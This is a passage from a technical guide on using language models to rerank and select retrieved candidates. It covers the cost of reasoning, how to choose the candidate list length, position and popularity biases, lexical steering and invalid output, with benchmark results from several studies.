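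Writing about the query can be even more useful before retrieval. In Apparaju and Gupta's tests, BM25 alone had an nDCG@10 of .145 on BRIGHT. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first expanded the query with related terms, without reasoning, the score rose to .289 for less than a fifth of a cent.

### When to pay for reasoning

A sensible default is to turn reasoning off, or to use the lowest setting if it can't be turned off. This applies especially to pointwise systems that use the probability of "yes", and to any system that compares that probability with a cut-off. Reasoning is worth testing when users can wait for the answer and the model has to check several conditions or infer a connection the text does not state.

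The gain also has to justify the price. If reasoning adds c to the cost of a query, recall is R, and selection accuracy rises by d, then each additional right answer costs

c / (R × d)

If reasoning costs an extra cent per query, recall is 80% and the gain is 4 points, each additional right answer costs $0.01 / (0.8 × 0.04), or about 31 cents. This may be cheap for matching medical records and far too expensive for ordering search results. With a recall of 1.1%, as in Wang's Movies test, the same gain would cost more than $20 per additional right answer, so the money would be better spent on retrieval.

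The builder can measure d on queries whose right answer is in the list by running the same model on the same candidates in the same order and changing only the reasoning setting. Useful settings to compare are no reasoning, a budget of a few hundred tokens, and a budget of about 2,000. The model should reply with a candidate's ID or a graded score in every run, because a yes/no probability would put the reasoning runs at a disadvantage. Repeating each run on some queries shows how many answers change by chance.

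One more run should use a stronger model with little or no reasoning, at about the same cost per query as the 2,000-token run. If the stronger model does better, the money is better spent on it than on extra reasoning, even if the reasoning improves the weaker model's results.

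## Choosing how many candidates to show

A longer candidate list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also gives the model more wrong candidates to choose from. As the list size k grows, recall R(k) rises or stays level, while selection accuracy S(k), which is how often the model picks the right answer when it is in the list, usually falls. Overall accuracy is R(k) × S(k), so a longer list helps only if the gain in recall outweighs the loss in selection accuracy.

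### When a longer list pays

Going from k candidates to a larger number k′ improves accuracy only if R(k′) × S(k′) is greater than R(k) × S(k). Rearranged, the condition is

R(k′) / R(k) > S(k) / S(k′)

The left side depends only on the retriever, so a builder can compute it without running the language model. It also determines how far selection accuracy can fall before the longer list does worse overall than the shorter one, which is a relative fall of 1 − R(k)/R(k′).

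Wang and Luo report that ECHO, which links anonymous reviews to submissions, has a recall of 58.7% with 10 candidates, 67.4% with 20, 70.1% with 30, 75.8% with 50 and 81.5% with 100. Going from 20 candidates to 50 multiplies recall by 1.125, so it produces more correct matches only if selection accuracy falls by less than about 11%. GPT-6 Astra picked the right submission for 85% of the reviews where it was among the 20 candidates. With 50 candidates, it would have to pick correctly for more than 75% of such reviews to produce more matches overall.

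A list of 50 would contain the right submission for about 25 more of the 298 reviews. If GPT-6 Astra picked it for 12 of those 25, the longer list would increase the total number of correct answers as long as the extra wrong candidates caused the model to miss fewer than 12 of the 170 reviews it had matched correctly. Selection accuracy would fall from 85% to 81% even if it missed none of those 170, because the model does worse on the newly retrieved cases. A drop in selection accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the extra candidates confused the model.

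Wang and Luo chose 20 candidates because recall grows slowly beyond that. They did not measure selection accuracy at 50 or 100, so 20 may not be the most accurate size, but its lower cost is a good reason to use it. The model scores each candidate separately, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Going from 20 to 50 would raise the cost of the whole test from $2.70 to $6.90 for GPT-6 Luna and from $143 to about $358 for GPT-6 Astra. Even if Astra picked all 25 of the newly retrieved submissions and kept all its earlier right answers, each additional right answer would cost about $8.60.

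A longer list did help the tool-picking system at Alibaba Cloud, described earlier. Showing 15 candidates instead of 5 raised recall enough to offset a 12% fall in selection accuracy. Selection accuracy fell by only about 5%, so overall accuracy rose by nearly 6 points.

### A toy model

A simple invented model gives a sense of how quickly extra candidates can cancel a gain in recall. Suppose each wrong candidate has a 1% chance of beating the right one, independently of the others. A list of k candidates contains k − 1 wrong ones, so

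S(k) = 0.99^(k − 1)

The table combines this with ECHO's recall, which is real, and adds a version with a 0.1% chance:

| Candidates | ECHO's recall | Accuracy at 1% | Accuracy at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.7% | 54% | 58% |
| 20 | 67.4% | 56% | 66% |
| 30 | 70.1% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 75.8% | 46% | 72% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 30% | 74% |

If each extra candidate reduces selection accuracy by 1% of its current value, overall accuracy peaks at 20 candidates and then drops. Recall has to grow by about 1% of its current value per candidate to offset this loss. It grows by about 1.4% per candidate between 10 and 20 candidates, but by only 0.4% between 20 and 30. If the loss is 0.1% per candidate, overall accuracy is still rising at 100 candidates. A much longer list can therefore be worthwhile with a better model, even if the retriever stays the same.

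The best list size also depends on what the system has to return. If the right answer only needs to be in the top ten, the longest list is best in the 1% version. With 100 candidates, at least ten wrong ones would have to beat the right one to push it out, which almost never happens under these assumptions. The success rate would be close to the full recall of 81.5%.

Real lists usually behave better than the toy model, partly because lower-ranked candidates are often easier to reject. BM25 may return a document about bone china for a report on China's football team, but a language model is unlikely to pick it. A test in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026) suggests how harmless such candidates can be. Each list had 100 documents, including every right one for a scientific claim, and the rest were drawn at random. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe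 AI, scored an nDCG@10 of .979, which means it nearly always put the right documents at or near the top.

The toy model also assumes that every query is equally difficult. Suppose instead that each wrong candidate has no chance of winning on half the queries and a 2% chance on the other half. The average is still 1%, but with 100 candidates selection accuracy is 57% instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated on the hard queries.

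GPT-6 Astra did far better on long lists than the 1% version of the toy model predicts. In the earlier 20-review test without a shortlist, it was right for 14 reviews with an average of 480 candidates each. The toy model's accuracy for a list of that length is below 1%.

### Tests that score candidates one at a time

*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) is an early, clear statement of the problem. The researchers started from strong embedding retrievers and had rerankers, mainly cross-encoders, score more and more documents, up to using the reranker for the whole search. The best rerankers improved the results at first, but the benefit shrank as the number of documents grew, and beyond a certain point the extra documents could make the results worse.

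This decline probably happens because every reranker gives a few wrong documents very high scores, and a longer list contains more of them. A longer prompt can't explain it, because a cross-encoder reads one document at a time. Sending each candidate in a separate request is therefore not enough to avoid the problem.

Wang and Luo's results for GPT-6 Luna fit this explanation. The model ranked the right submission first for 24.8% of the 298 reviews when it scored only ECHO's top 20, and for 18.5% when it scored every possible submission. The full lists always contained the right submission, but the top 20 contained it for only 67.4% of reviews, so selection accuracy fell from 37% with the short lists to 18.5% with the full ones. Scoring every submission also cost $40.90 instead of $2.74. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model had a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens for the short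 lists and a low reasoning setting for the full ones.

In November 2026, Tatar and Şener compared 50 candidates with 100 using two current decision models, Jev and GPT-6 Luna. The task was to find the documents that support or contradict each of 300 scientific claims in SciFact, a test set with 5,183 documents. An embedding model retrieved the candidates, and each decision model gave every candidate a separate probability of relevance. With 50 candidates, nDCG@10 rose from .641 for the embedding order to .754 with GPT-6 Luna and .780 with Jev.

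Lists of 100 candidates contained more of the right documents than lists of 50, but the final scores barely changed. Tatar and Şener computed four confidence intervals for the change, and all of them included zero, though a test with 300 queries could have missed a small difference. Doubling the number of candidates also roughly doubled the cost of scoring. For Jev, 50 candidates cost about $1.55 per thousand queries, so many builders could afford 100, but the test showed no clear benefit from the larger list.

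### Tests that put the list in one prompt

A model that reads all the candidates together must handle a longer prompt and more wrong answers. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained RubricRanker, an 8-billion-parameter model, to read a list of search results and select a useful set of documents. They measured the quality of the answers that another model wrote from the selected documents.

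Liu and colleagues tried lists of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 documents on WebWalkerQA, which asks about information on websites, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Answer scores generally rose as the list grew to about 30 documents on WebWalkerQA and about 40 on HotpotQA, then levelled off or fell. The researchers suggest that the search had already found most of the relevant documents by then and that the long input made the reranker less accurate.

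The exact peaks are uncertain. The training lists had between 10 and 40 documents, so poor results at 50 may only mean that the model was never trained on lists that long. The WebWalkerQA test had only 200 questions, so RubricRanker's 58% score with 30 documents has a margin of error of about 7 points. Comparing list sizes on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but a small dip after 30 could still be chance. Both peaks are well above ten documents, though, so a very short list would have lost some of the benefit.

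Wang tested list sizes from 10 to 200 for product recommendation. GPT-4o-mini reranked products for the same 500 Amazon Beauty users at each size. Collaborative filtering alone had an nDCG@10 of .0051 throughout, because its own top ten doesn't depend on how many more products it returns. The p-values compare the model with it:

| Candidates | Recall | Model's nDCG@10 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | .0044 | .237 |
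| 20 | 1.9% | .0036 | .343 |
| 50 | 4.7% | .0026 | .128 |
| 100 | 8.2% | .0026 | .263 |
| 200 | 12.9% | .0023 | .069 |

Wang concludes that a larger list raises the highest score the model could reach but lowers its actual score by spreading its attention over more wrong products. No single difference is significant, though the pattern looks clear. The total drop, from .0051 to .0023, could come from only one or two of the 500 users.

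In the main tests, the model saw only the first 30 products, and Wang does not say whether this limit was raised in the sweep. If it stayed at 30, the prompts for 50, 100 and 200 candidates were identical, which would explain the nearly equal scores at those sizes. The same model's score also varied by .0013 between two other runs with 30 products, so part of the decline may be chance. The sweep is weak evidence that long lists do harm, but it doesn't show that they help.

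### Newer models and longer lists

The best comparison of models across list sizes comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*. They asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had advanced, or could have advanced, one of their own projects. A system has to find those papers among about 191,000, given only the research question as it stood at the start of the project.

An embedding model retrieved 20, 40, 80 or 160 papers per question, and six language models reranked them. The score is recall@5, the share of right papers in the final top five. Kim and colleagues also ran an injected version, in which they replaced some wrong papers with any right ones that the retriever had missed. The list kept its length, and the same model then ranked it. These are the results for 50 questions about a project's central problem:

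| Model | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20, injected | 160, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .27 | .29 | .26 | .28 | .38 | .29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .22 | .24 | .20 | .24 | .36 | .24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .31 | .30 | .27 | .30 | .47 | .35 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | .33 | .32 | .33 | .33 | .51 | .33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | .26 | .29 | .28 | .32 | .47 | .34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | .31 | .34 | .35 | .37 | .60 | .47 |

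When the retrieved lists had eight times as many candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 each gained .06, and the other four models gained almost nothing. On 50 narrower questions about one subfield, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from .22 to .26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from .18 to .21, while the other four changed by .02 or less. Fifty questions are too few to conclude much from any one of these differences, but Claude Fable 5.1 is the only model whose score did not fall at any increase in list size on either kind of question.

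The injected lists contain every right paper at every size, so any fall in the score must come from the ranking. All six models scored lower with 160 candidates than with 20, by 22% to 35% on the central questions and by 27% to 46% on the narrower ones. The newer models scored higher at both sizes, but their relative losses were not consistently smaller. Claude Fable 5.1 had the smallest relative loss on the central questions but only the fourth smallest on the narrower ones.

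Part of this loss may come from how the longer lists were ranked. The models ranked 20 papers in a single call, but for longer lists Kim and colleagues used a tournament that promoted only four papers from each batch of 20. The narrower questions have six right papers on average, so some would be dropped if all six landed in the same batch. No prompt held more than 20 papers, so the test doesn't measure how well these models handle 160 candidates in one prompt.

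These lists are also unusually hard to choose from, because the papers that the researchers had considered and rejected were at least as similar to the question as the ones they chose. A candidate in 120th place may look as plausible as one in fifth, which makes the task closer to the toy model than a search for a football team would be.

Claude Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026 and probably include many of the finished projects. This could have raised its scores at every list size and helped it pick out correct papers that the retriever had ranked low.

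Other results for fairly recent models also favour lists longer than ten. In Sharifymoghaddam and Lin's test on difficult research questions, both gpt-oss models ranked better with 20 candidates than with 10, and better still with 50. Newer models seem to benefit more from longer lists because they are better at recognising a right answer that the retriever ranked low. There is much weaker evidence that extra wrong candidates do them less harm. It is therefore worth testing longer lists with a strong model before adopting them.

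### Choosing k on development data

The builder first retrieves a long list of candidates, perhaps 200, for each of a few hundred queries with known answers and records the position of each right answer. This run gives recall at every list size up to 200 and doesn't require a language model.

Recall alone can rule out some sizes. A list of k is too short if its recall is below the accuracy the product needs, or below an accuracy the model has already reached with another size. GPT-6 Astra got 57.0% of the reviews right with 20 candidates. To match that with 10, where recall is 58.7%, it would need a selection accuracy of 97%. Recall also limits how much a longer list can help. Going from 50 to 100 candidates would add at most about 5.7 points to ECHO's accuracy, even if the model picked every newly retrieved answer and kept all its correct choices from the shorter list. If that gain wouldn't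 justify the cost, there is no need to test the longer list.

The builder then runs the model at three or four of the remaining sizes, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80. How many runs this takes depends on the format:

- If the model scores each candidate separately, one run at the largest size is enough. The scores don't depend on the other candidates, so a program can find the winner among the first 10, 20 or 40 afterwards. Tatar and Şener saved money in a similar way by reusing their scores for the first 50 candidates when they extended the list to 100.
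- If the model sees several candidates in one prompt, each size needs its own run, because extra candidates can change how the model judges the others.

A test of different list lengths should keep everything else the same, including the amount of text per candidate. If the prompt has a fixed length limit, doubling the list may cut each description in half, and the test couldn't then separate the effects of the two changes. The program should log how many candidates reached the model, so that nobody mistakes a window of 30 candidates for a list of 200.

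As in the pilot test, the informative queries are those that only one of the two list sizes gets right. Suppose that on 500 queries, going from 20 to 40 candidates gains 15 right answers and loses 12. Accuracy rises by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance and probably isn't worth twice the cost. If the model rarely picks the newly retrieved answers, it may need more text about each candidate, or it may be too weak. If it picks them but loses many answers it got right with the shorter list, a stronger model or a different format might make the longer list worthwhile.

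When several list sizes perform about equally well, the smallest is usually the best choice because it is cheaper and faster. As with the choice of prompt, the builder should measure final accuracy on queries that were not used to make the choice.

A system can also vary the list size from query to query. Wang used the spread of the collaborative-filtering scores to choose between 50 and 500 candidates for each user. Recall rose by between 69% and 112% with two to three times as many candidates, but nDCG@10 did not differ significantly from that of a fixed list of 100. A fixed size is easier to test, so it makes sense to start with one.

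Changing the retriever or the language model can change the best list length. A better retriever tends to rank right answers higher, so a shorter list may be enough, while a better model can make a longer list worthwhile. After replacing either one, the builder should repeat the test with at least one longer and one shorter list than the current one.

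## Why the model picks wrongly when the right answer is in the list

When the prompt contains the right answer and the model still picks another candidate, a better retriever won't fix the error. The model may have picked the wrong candidate because of its position in the list, its famous name, its similarity to the right entry, or the number of words it shares with the query. Some apparent errors are acceptable answers that the test set doesn't count as right. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others, so the builder has to find out which one is causing the errors.

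### The order of the candidates

A language model often changes its answer when the same candidates appear in a different order, although the order should not matter. One cause is that a typical model processes a prompt from left to right, so its interpretation of each candidate can depend on earlier candidates but not later ones. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, point to two more causes. Attention tends to fade with distance and to favour the start of a text, regardless of content. Rerankers also train on lists in a retriever's order, where most of the relevant passages are near the top, so they can learn to prefer early passages.

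Gruber tested this by shuffling the candidates given to decision models that read them all in one request. On SciFact, the test set of scientific claims, each model ranked BM25's top 100 twice, reading them once in first-stage order and once in random order. Gruber broke tied scores at random in both runs so that ties couldn't restore the first-stage order. BM25 alone had an nDCG@10 of .679.

| Model | First-stage order | Shuffled | Change |
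|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | .782 | .793 | +.011 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | .800 | .803 | +.003 |
| Perplexity Flash v1.3 | .795 | .759 | −.036 |
| Perplexity v1.3 | .802 | .753 | −.049 |
| Perplexity v1.2 | .787 | .657 | −.130 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | .525 | .180 | −.345 |

With shuffled candidates, Perplexity v1.2 did worse than BM25. But it scored .800 when it judged each passage in a separate request, and Drex Max scored .793 the same way. Both models could recognise the right documents, but not reliably among 100 candidates in one prompt. In a pilot with 20 candidates, shuffling changed the scores of three models by at most .016.

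Gruber also shuffled the candidates for Perplexity v1.3 on all 35 test sets, and its mean score fell from .538 to .520. The drop was about .03 on web passages, BEIR and full news articles, where a request can hold 100 candidates. It was less than .01 on the German documents and text chunks, where a request had 20 candidates, and on BRIGHT, where the first-stage order is not very informative.

Gruber argues that relying on the order of the candidates is harmless when a good retriever produced it, because the order is then evidence of relevance. *ResRank* (2026) makes the same argument for its listwise reranker, which lost over 6 points out of 100 on BEIR when its candidates were given in reverse order. On this view, relying on the order is a problem only when the order means nothing, such as when a hybrid search joins keyword and embedding results without a common ranking, or a program lists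 the candidates alphabetically.

A reranker is most useful when the retriever has ranked the right answer low, but a model that relies on the retriever's order is least likely to correct the ranking in those cases. Qiao and colleagues gave existing listwise rerankers 20 passages per query and moved the relevant one through every position. The rerankers did worse when it came later in the list. The researchers then trained DebiasFirst on lists in which each passage appeared in many positions, with extra weight on the moves up or down the list that an earlier model rarely made. Its accuracy was nearly the same wherever the relevant passage appeared.

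DebiasFirst did worse than competing methods when the relevant passage was already in the first three or four places. Even so, its average nDCG@10 on ten test sets was .524 with passages in first-stage order and .520 with them shuffled. FIRST, the single-token reranker it builds on, averaged .516 and .498. Relying less on the order therefore did not lower the average score, even when the order was good.

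A builder can test a selector on queries whose right answer is in the list, running each query with the candidates in first-stage order, in two or three random orders, and twice in the same order. The repeated run shows how many picks change by chance. If many more picks change when the order changes, the model's choices depend on the order. It also helps to record the positions of the wrong picks, because models don't always favour the top of the list. In one of the tests described below, Llama-3.2-3B favoured candidates near the end.

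### Averaging over shuffled orders

One remedy is to shuffle the list several times, have the model rank each version, and combine the rankings. A simple way to combine them is the Borda count. With four candidates, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0.

Suppose a model would rank the candidates for "England" in the order football team, country, cricket team, New England, but always moves whichever candidate it sees first to the top. Three shuffled passes might give these rankings (an invented example):

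| Pass | Shown first | Ranking returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country | Country, football team, cricket team, New England |
| 2 | Football team | Football team, country, cricket team, New England |
| 3 | Cricket team | Cricket team, football team, country, New England |

The football team gets 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points, the country 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, the cricket team 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and New England 0. The football team wins, although it came first in only one pass. If the model had returned only its top pick each time, the vote would have been a three-way tie, so full rankings or scores are more useful than single picks.

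*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested averaging several passes as a remedy, using three small open models on film and book recommendation. Each list had 25 candidates, including a right item. The researchers presented every list in 20 different orders and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. For Llama-3.2-3B on films, Kendall's τ was .64 with one pass, which means that two orders of the same list produced opposite rankings for about 18% of candidate pairs. Averaging three passes raised τ to .75 and cut the disagreement to about 13%.

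Across the three models and two datasets, averaging made the rankings more stable, raising τ by .10 to .14, but hardly changed their accuracy. The change in the share of lists with a right item in the top five ranged from a fall of .008 to a rise of .016.

Two other methods in the same tests also show that stability and accuracy don't always go together. One has the model pick the best candidate, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats. This produced the most stable rankings, with a τ between .76 and .83, but took 25 passes in sequence and was about as accurate as a single pass. The other, STELLA, first measures which positions a model favours and then corrects for them, using up to ten passes per query. In all six tests it put a right item in the top five more often than any other method, beating a single pass by .006 to .070, but its τ was below .13.

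STELLA's low τ may not matter much for a selector. τ counts all 25 places, but STELLA uses only the model's top pick from each pass, and those picks give little information about the lower places. A builder who needs one answer should measure how often the top pick is right and how often it changes.

Averaging three passes takes three times as much compute, although the passes can run at the same time. This may be worthwhile if users would notice different answers to the same query, or if the candidates have no meaningful order. Averaging can only remove errors that vary with the order, so if the model ranks the country first in every pass, the country will still be chosen.

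### Separate scores and blending

Scoring each candidate in its own request removes the effect of order. Every request repeats the query and the question, so the extra cost is greatest when the candidates are short. Gruber found that with Perplexity v1.2, separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as a single request on most BEIR sets, about four times as much on short social media posts, and only a few per cent more on long documents. With Perplexity v1.3, separate scoring ranked the candidates slightly less well than a single request that listed them in first-stage order, but better than one that listed them in random order.

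A reranker can be designed so that the order of the candidates doesn't affect its choice. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a model that prevents candidates from attending to each other and gives them all the same starting position. It needs only one pass, but it can't compare candidates directly, and developers can't add this design to a commercial model through an API.

Shuffling and separate scoring both discard the retriever's ranking, which may contain useful evidence. Blending the model's score with the retriever's score restores that evidence with almost no extra computation, because both scores already exist. In Wang and Luo's study, though, blending helped only the weaker models.

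The simplest form of blending uses the first-stage order only to break ties. GPT-6 Luna rounds its probabilities so heavily that Gruber often found only four or five different scores among 100 candidates. On the biology questions in BRIGHT, it scored .315 when ties kept the first-stage order and .293 when Gruber broke them at random.

### Famous names

A language model has usually read far more about a famous entity than about an obscure one with the same name. This can lead it to pick the famous one even when the text in the prompt supports the other. Polat and colleagues examined 30 disagreement cases from their news test set, with GPT-5.4-mini as the selector. The "England" errors described earlier come from this sample and occurred with candidates from both BM25 and Wikipedia's search. The researchers attribute them to the model's preference for the more popular meaning. The 30 cases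 show that this error occurs, but not how common it is.

Their results on ShadowLinks give a better idea of its size. In the Top set, the famous entity is right, and in the Shadow set, a less famous one with a similar name is right. Dividing each model's score by BM25's recall gives its approximate selection accuracy:

| Selector | Famous entity is right | Less famous entity is right |
|---|---|---|
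| Mistral-Nemo-12B, fine-tuned | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 91% |

These figures may be a few points too high, because F1 penalises an abstention less than a wrong pick. Every model did worse when the less famous entity was right, but the gap ranges from 20 points for Mistral-Nemo to 3 for Qwen3-32B. A better model can therefore remove much of the problem. Blending with BM25 would probably make the problem worse, since BM25 ranked the right entity first for only 12.3% of the names in the Shadow set.

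To check whether fame caused a particular error, a builder can delete the famous candidate and run the query again. If the model now picks the right answer, the famous candidate probably caused the error. To measure how large the problem is, the builder can run a comparison like the one between Top and Shadow, using names from their own data.

General instructions may not be enough to prevent these errors. Polat and colleagues already instructed the model to ignore candidates that share a name but refer to something else. A specific rule, such as "in a match report, a country's name refers to its team", is more promising. It also settles a real ambiguity, because a reader could reasonably take "England" to mean the country.

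### Near-duplicate candidates

The model can also interpret the text correctly but pick the wrong entry from several similar ones. For "Asian Cup" in a report on the 1996 tournament, the trained encoder retrieved the entry for that year's competition, the general entry for the Asian Cup, and several regional variants. GPT-5.4-mini picked the general entry. For "Japan", the encoder retrieved both the correct national football team and the under-23 team.

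BM25 returned fewer of these close neighbours, which led Polat and colleagues to conclude that candidate quality matters more than recall. Their scores for the same news test set only partly support this. When the right entry was in the list, GPT-5.4-mini picked it about 97% of the time with BM25's candidates and 94% with the encoder's. But the encoder retrieved the right entry for 97.7% of names, against 92.2% for BM25, and its final score was 3 points higher. Some of the names for which only the encoder retrieved the right entry may also have been harder.

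A useful test is to show the model only the right entry and the one it chose, in both orders. If it picks the right one both times, the other candidates contributed to the error, and a second call that compares the two or three best candidates may fix it. If it still picks the wrong one, the descriptions may lack the detail that distinguishes the two entries. When Wikipedia's search supplied the candidates for "Asian Cup", the descriptions were too general to identify the 1996 edition, and the model chose none of them.

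The remedy is to begin each description with whatever distinguishes the entry from its neighbours, such as the year, the age group or the sport. A program can prepare these descriptions once for the whole collection, but the extra text adds to the cost of every query. Thirty more words for each of 16 candidates add about 640 tokens, or 0.6 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price, to each query.

### Words shared with the query

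A wrong candidate can repeat the query's words while the right one uses different words. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this misleads rerankers. One of the datasets it uses, DRUID, pairs claims from the internet with about four passages each, and a passage is right if it contains enough evidence to judge the claim. In one example, the claim is that WikiLeaks published a list of people with "black money" in Swiss banks. The right passages explain that WikiLeaks never published such a list. One wrong passage repeats words from the claim but is only a note about an attached "List of Black Money Holders".

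The researchers measured how misleading the wording was for each query by computing

D = highest BM25 score of a right passage − highest BM25 score of a wrong passage

When D is negative, a wrong passage matches the query's words better than any right one. On the fifth of DRUID claims where D was below −0.5, GPT-4o ranked a right passage first only 32% of the time, compared with 83% on the rest. A commercial reranker from Cohere fell from 83% to 10%, but the comparison is biased against it because DRUID's passages were selected with a Cohere reranker.

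About half of the passages in DRUID are right, so a random pick would be right about half the time on the whole dataset. Unless the difficult fifth had a much smaller share of right passages, GPT-4o did worse than chance there, which suggests that the shared words misled it.

The prompt explains part of the problem. The standard prompt gave the claim as the query and didn't say that the system was looking for evidence about whether the claim was true. A passage that repeats the claim may well be relevant to it as a topic, even though the passage is useless for checking it. When the researchers rewrote the query as "Is the following claim accurate?" and added who had made the claim, GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole dataset rose from 73% to 83%.

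Missing context can also make the model pick wrongly, since a passage cut from a web page may never name its subject. Adding the page title raised the Cohere reranker's accuracy from 65% to 77% on questions about Wikipedia passages, though GPT-4o stayed at 85%. On DRUID, where many titles were missing or inaccurate, adding them raised accuracy by at most 4 points.

Later evidence shows that newer models do more than match words. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) gave three models 345 sets of eight news articles, each set about a single story. GPT-5-mini's rankings had a Kendall's τ of .41 with BM25's, so the two agreed on about 20 of the 28 pairs in each set. Kendall's τ with BM25 was .33 for Qwen2.5-7B and .19 for Llama-3.1-8B. The articles aren't labeled right or wrong, so these results don't show how often shared words caused an error.

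Gruber's results on BRIGHT are stronger evidence. The benchmark's relevant documents are hard to find by matching words, yet the best decision model nearly doubled BM25's score, so current models can often find relevant text that doesn't repeat the query. Hagström and colleagues compared misleading queries with the rest, but neither of these studies does, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

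A builder needs only the BM25 scores of the labelled candidates to compute D for each query, and can then compare the selector's accuracy on queries with a negative D to its accuracy on the others. If the gap is large, the first thing to try is a prompt that explains what makes a candidate right.

### Errors that may not be errors

Some queries have several good answers, but the test set accepts only one. *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) presents a dataset of ideas that researchers had combined or borrowed from other fields. Given a research problem, a system has to find the idea that the original paper used. A trained embedding model retrieved the candidates, and GPT-4o then reranked the first 20.

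Reranking put the recorded answer in the top ten for 19.2% of queries, up from 17.8%, but in the top three for 10.0%, down from 11.0%. Sternlicht and Hope examined 30 cases in which the recorded answer had dropped and described two common patterns.

In some cases, GPT-4o moved up a different answer that was just as reasonable. One query asked what could inspire language models to make more rational decisions. The recorded answer, "principles of rational decision-making", fell from second to sixth place. GPT-4o's first choice was a game theory framework for reasoning several steps ahead, which is more specific and arguably more useful.

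In other cases, the list contained several versions of the recorded answer. "Direct preference optimization", a method for training language models on human preferences, fell from third to fifth place partly because three longer descriptions of the same method ranked above it. The test counted this as a loss, although a user would have found the method in first place.

The researchers don't say how many of the 30 cases followed each pattern, so the analysis can't show how much of the drop was real. In a separate user study, five researchers ranked suggestions from six sources for 100 queries. They placed the system's top suggestion about as high as the recorded answer, which suggests that the automatic score was too harsh.

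To check whether picks scored as wrong are in fact acceptable, a builder can show a judge who knows the subject the query, the model's pick and the recorded answer, without saying which is which, and ask whether each answer is acceptable. Suppose the right answer is in the list for 450 queries and the model picks it for 400, so selection accuracy is 89%. If the judge accepts 15 of the other 50 picks, the corrected accuracy is 92%. Any system compared with this one needs the same check, because correcting only one system's score would give it an unfair advantage. Merging duplicate entries before the test saves some of this work.

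## Answers that are not in the list, and other invalid output

A program can't recognise a wrong pick unless it knows the right answer, but it can recognise most invalid output, because it knows which candidates it showed. Suppose the prompt contains eight candidates numbered 1 to 8. The reply can have five kinds of fault:

- **An identifier from outside the list**, such as 21.
- **An invented name.** The model writes a name instead of a number, and no candidate has that name.
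- **A repeated candidate**, where a ranking contains the same number twice.
- **An omitted candidate**, where a ranking leaves a number out.
- **A refusal or an unreadable reply**, from which the program can't extract any answer.

Out-of-list answers, whether identifiers or invented names, do the most harm in a selector. A model that has to copy long database IDs can get one digit wrong and produce the ID of another real entry, so the program should check the reply against the candidates in the prompt, not the whole database. Repeats and omissions occur only in rankings, so a system that asks for one candidate doesn't have to handle them.

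### Fault rates when the model has a list

*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* gives some early counts. In 2023, three OpenAI models each reranked 100 passages for 97 queries, in windows of 20:

| Model | Repeats | Omissions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0 | 280 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 153 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

These counts are hard to convert into rates because the paper describes the omissions once as missing passages and once as the number of incomplete replies. Each model wrote about 900 replies, and each reply should have listed 20 passages. If the count is of missing passages, text-davinci-003 left out about 1.6% of the passages. If it is of incomplete replies, about 31% of the model's replies were incomplete. Some refusals stated that no passage was directly relevant, which may have been a sensible response to a poor list, but the required format did not allow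 it.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues published clearer figures in 2025 for their RankLLM software. The models reranked BM25's top 100 for five years of TREC Deep Learning queries, and each reply counts in only one column:

| Model and prompt | Valid | Wrong format | Repeats | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr, trained to rank lists | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
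| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 2.4% | 26.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RankGPT prompt | 63.4% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LRL prompt | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.1% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, APEER prompt | 22.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 75.7% |

Training on the task can nearly eliminate these faults. Three trained models gave valid replies at least 99.9% of the time, although a fourth did so only 87.2% of the time. Among general models, Qwen2.5 typically repeated candidates, while GPT-4o-mini left them out. A different prompt nearly tripled GPT-4o-mini's omissions. The table doesn't report how often models gave identifiers from outside the list.

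In a 2026 audit of political labelling, Mishra and colleagues counted replies that the program couldn't match to any available label, either because the model had invented a label or because the formatting was wrong. On 200 manifesto sentences with 49 possible labels, the share was 43.5% for Gemma-7B, 8.5% for Mistral-7B, 0.5% for Llama-3-8B and zero for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had deliberately attached the definitions to the wrong labels in this test, which may have made it harder than ordinary labelling. Adding the list of valid labels to a prompt that had contained only labelled examples reduced the share of unusable replies from Mistral-7B on the manifesto test set from 16.4% to 4.7%.

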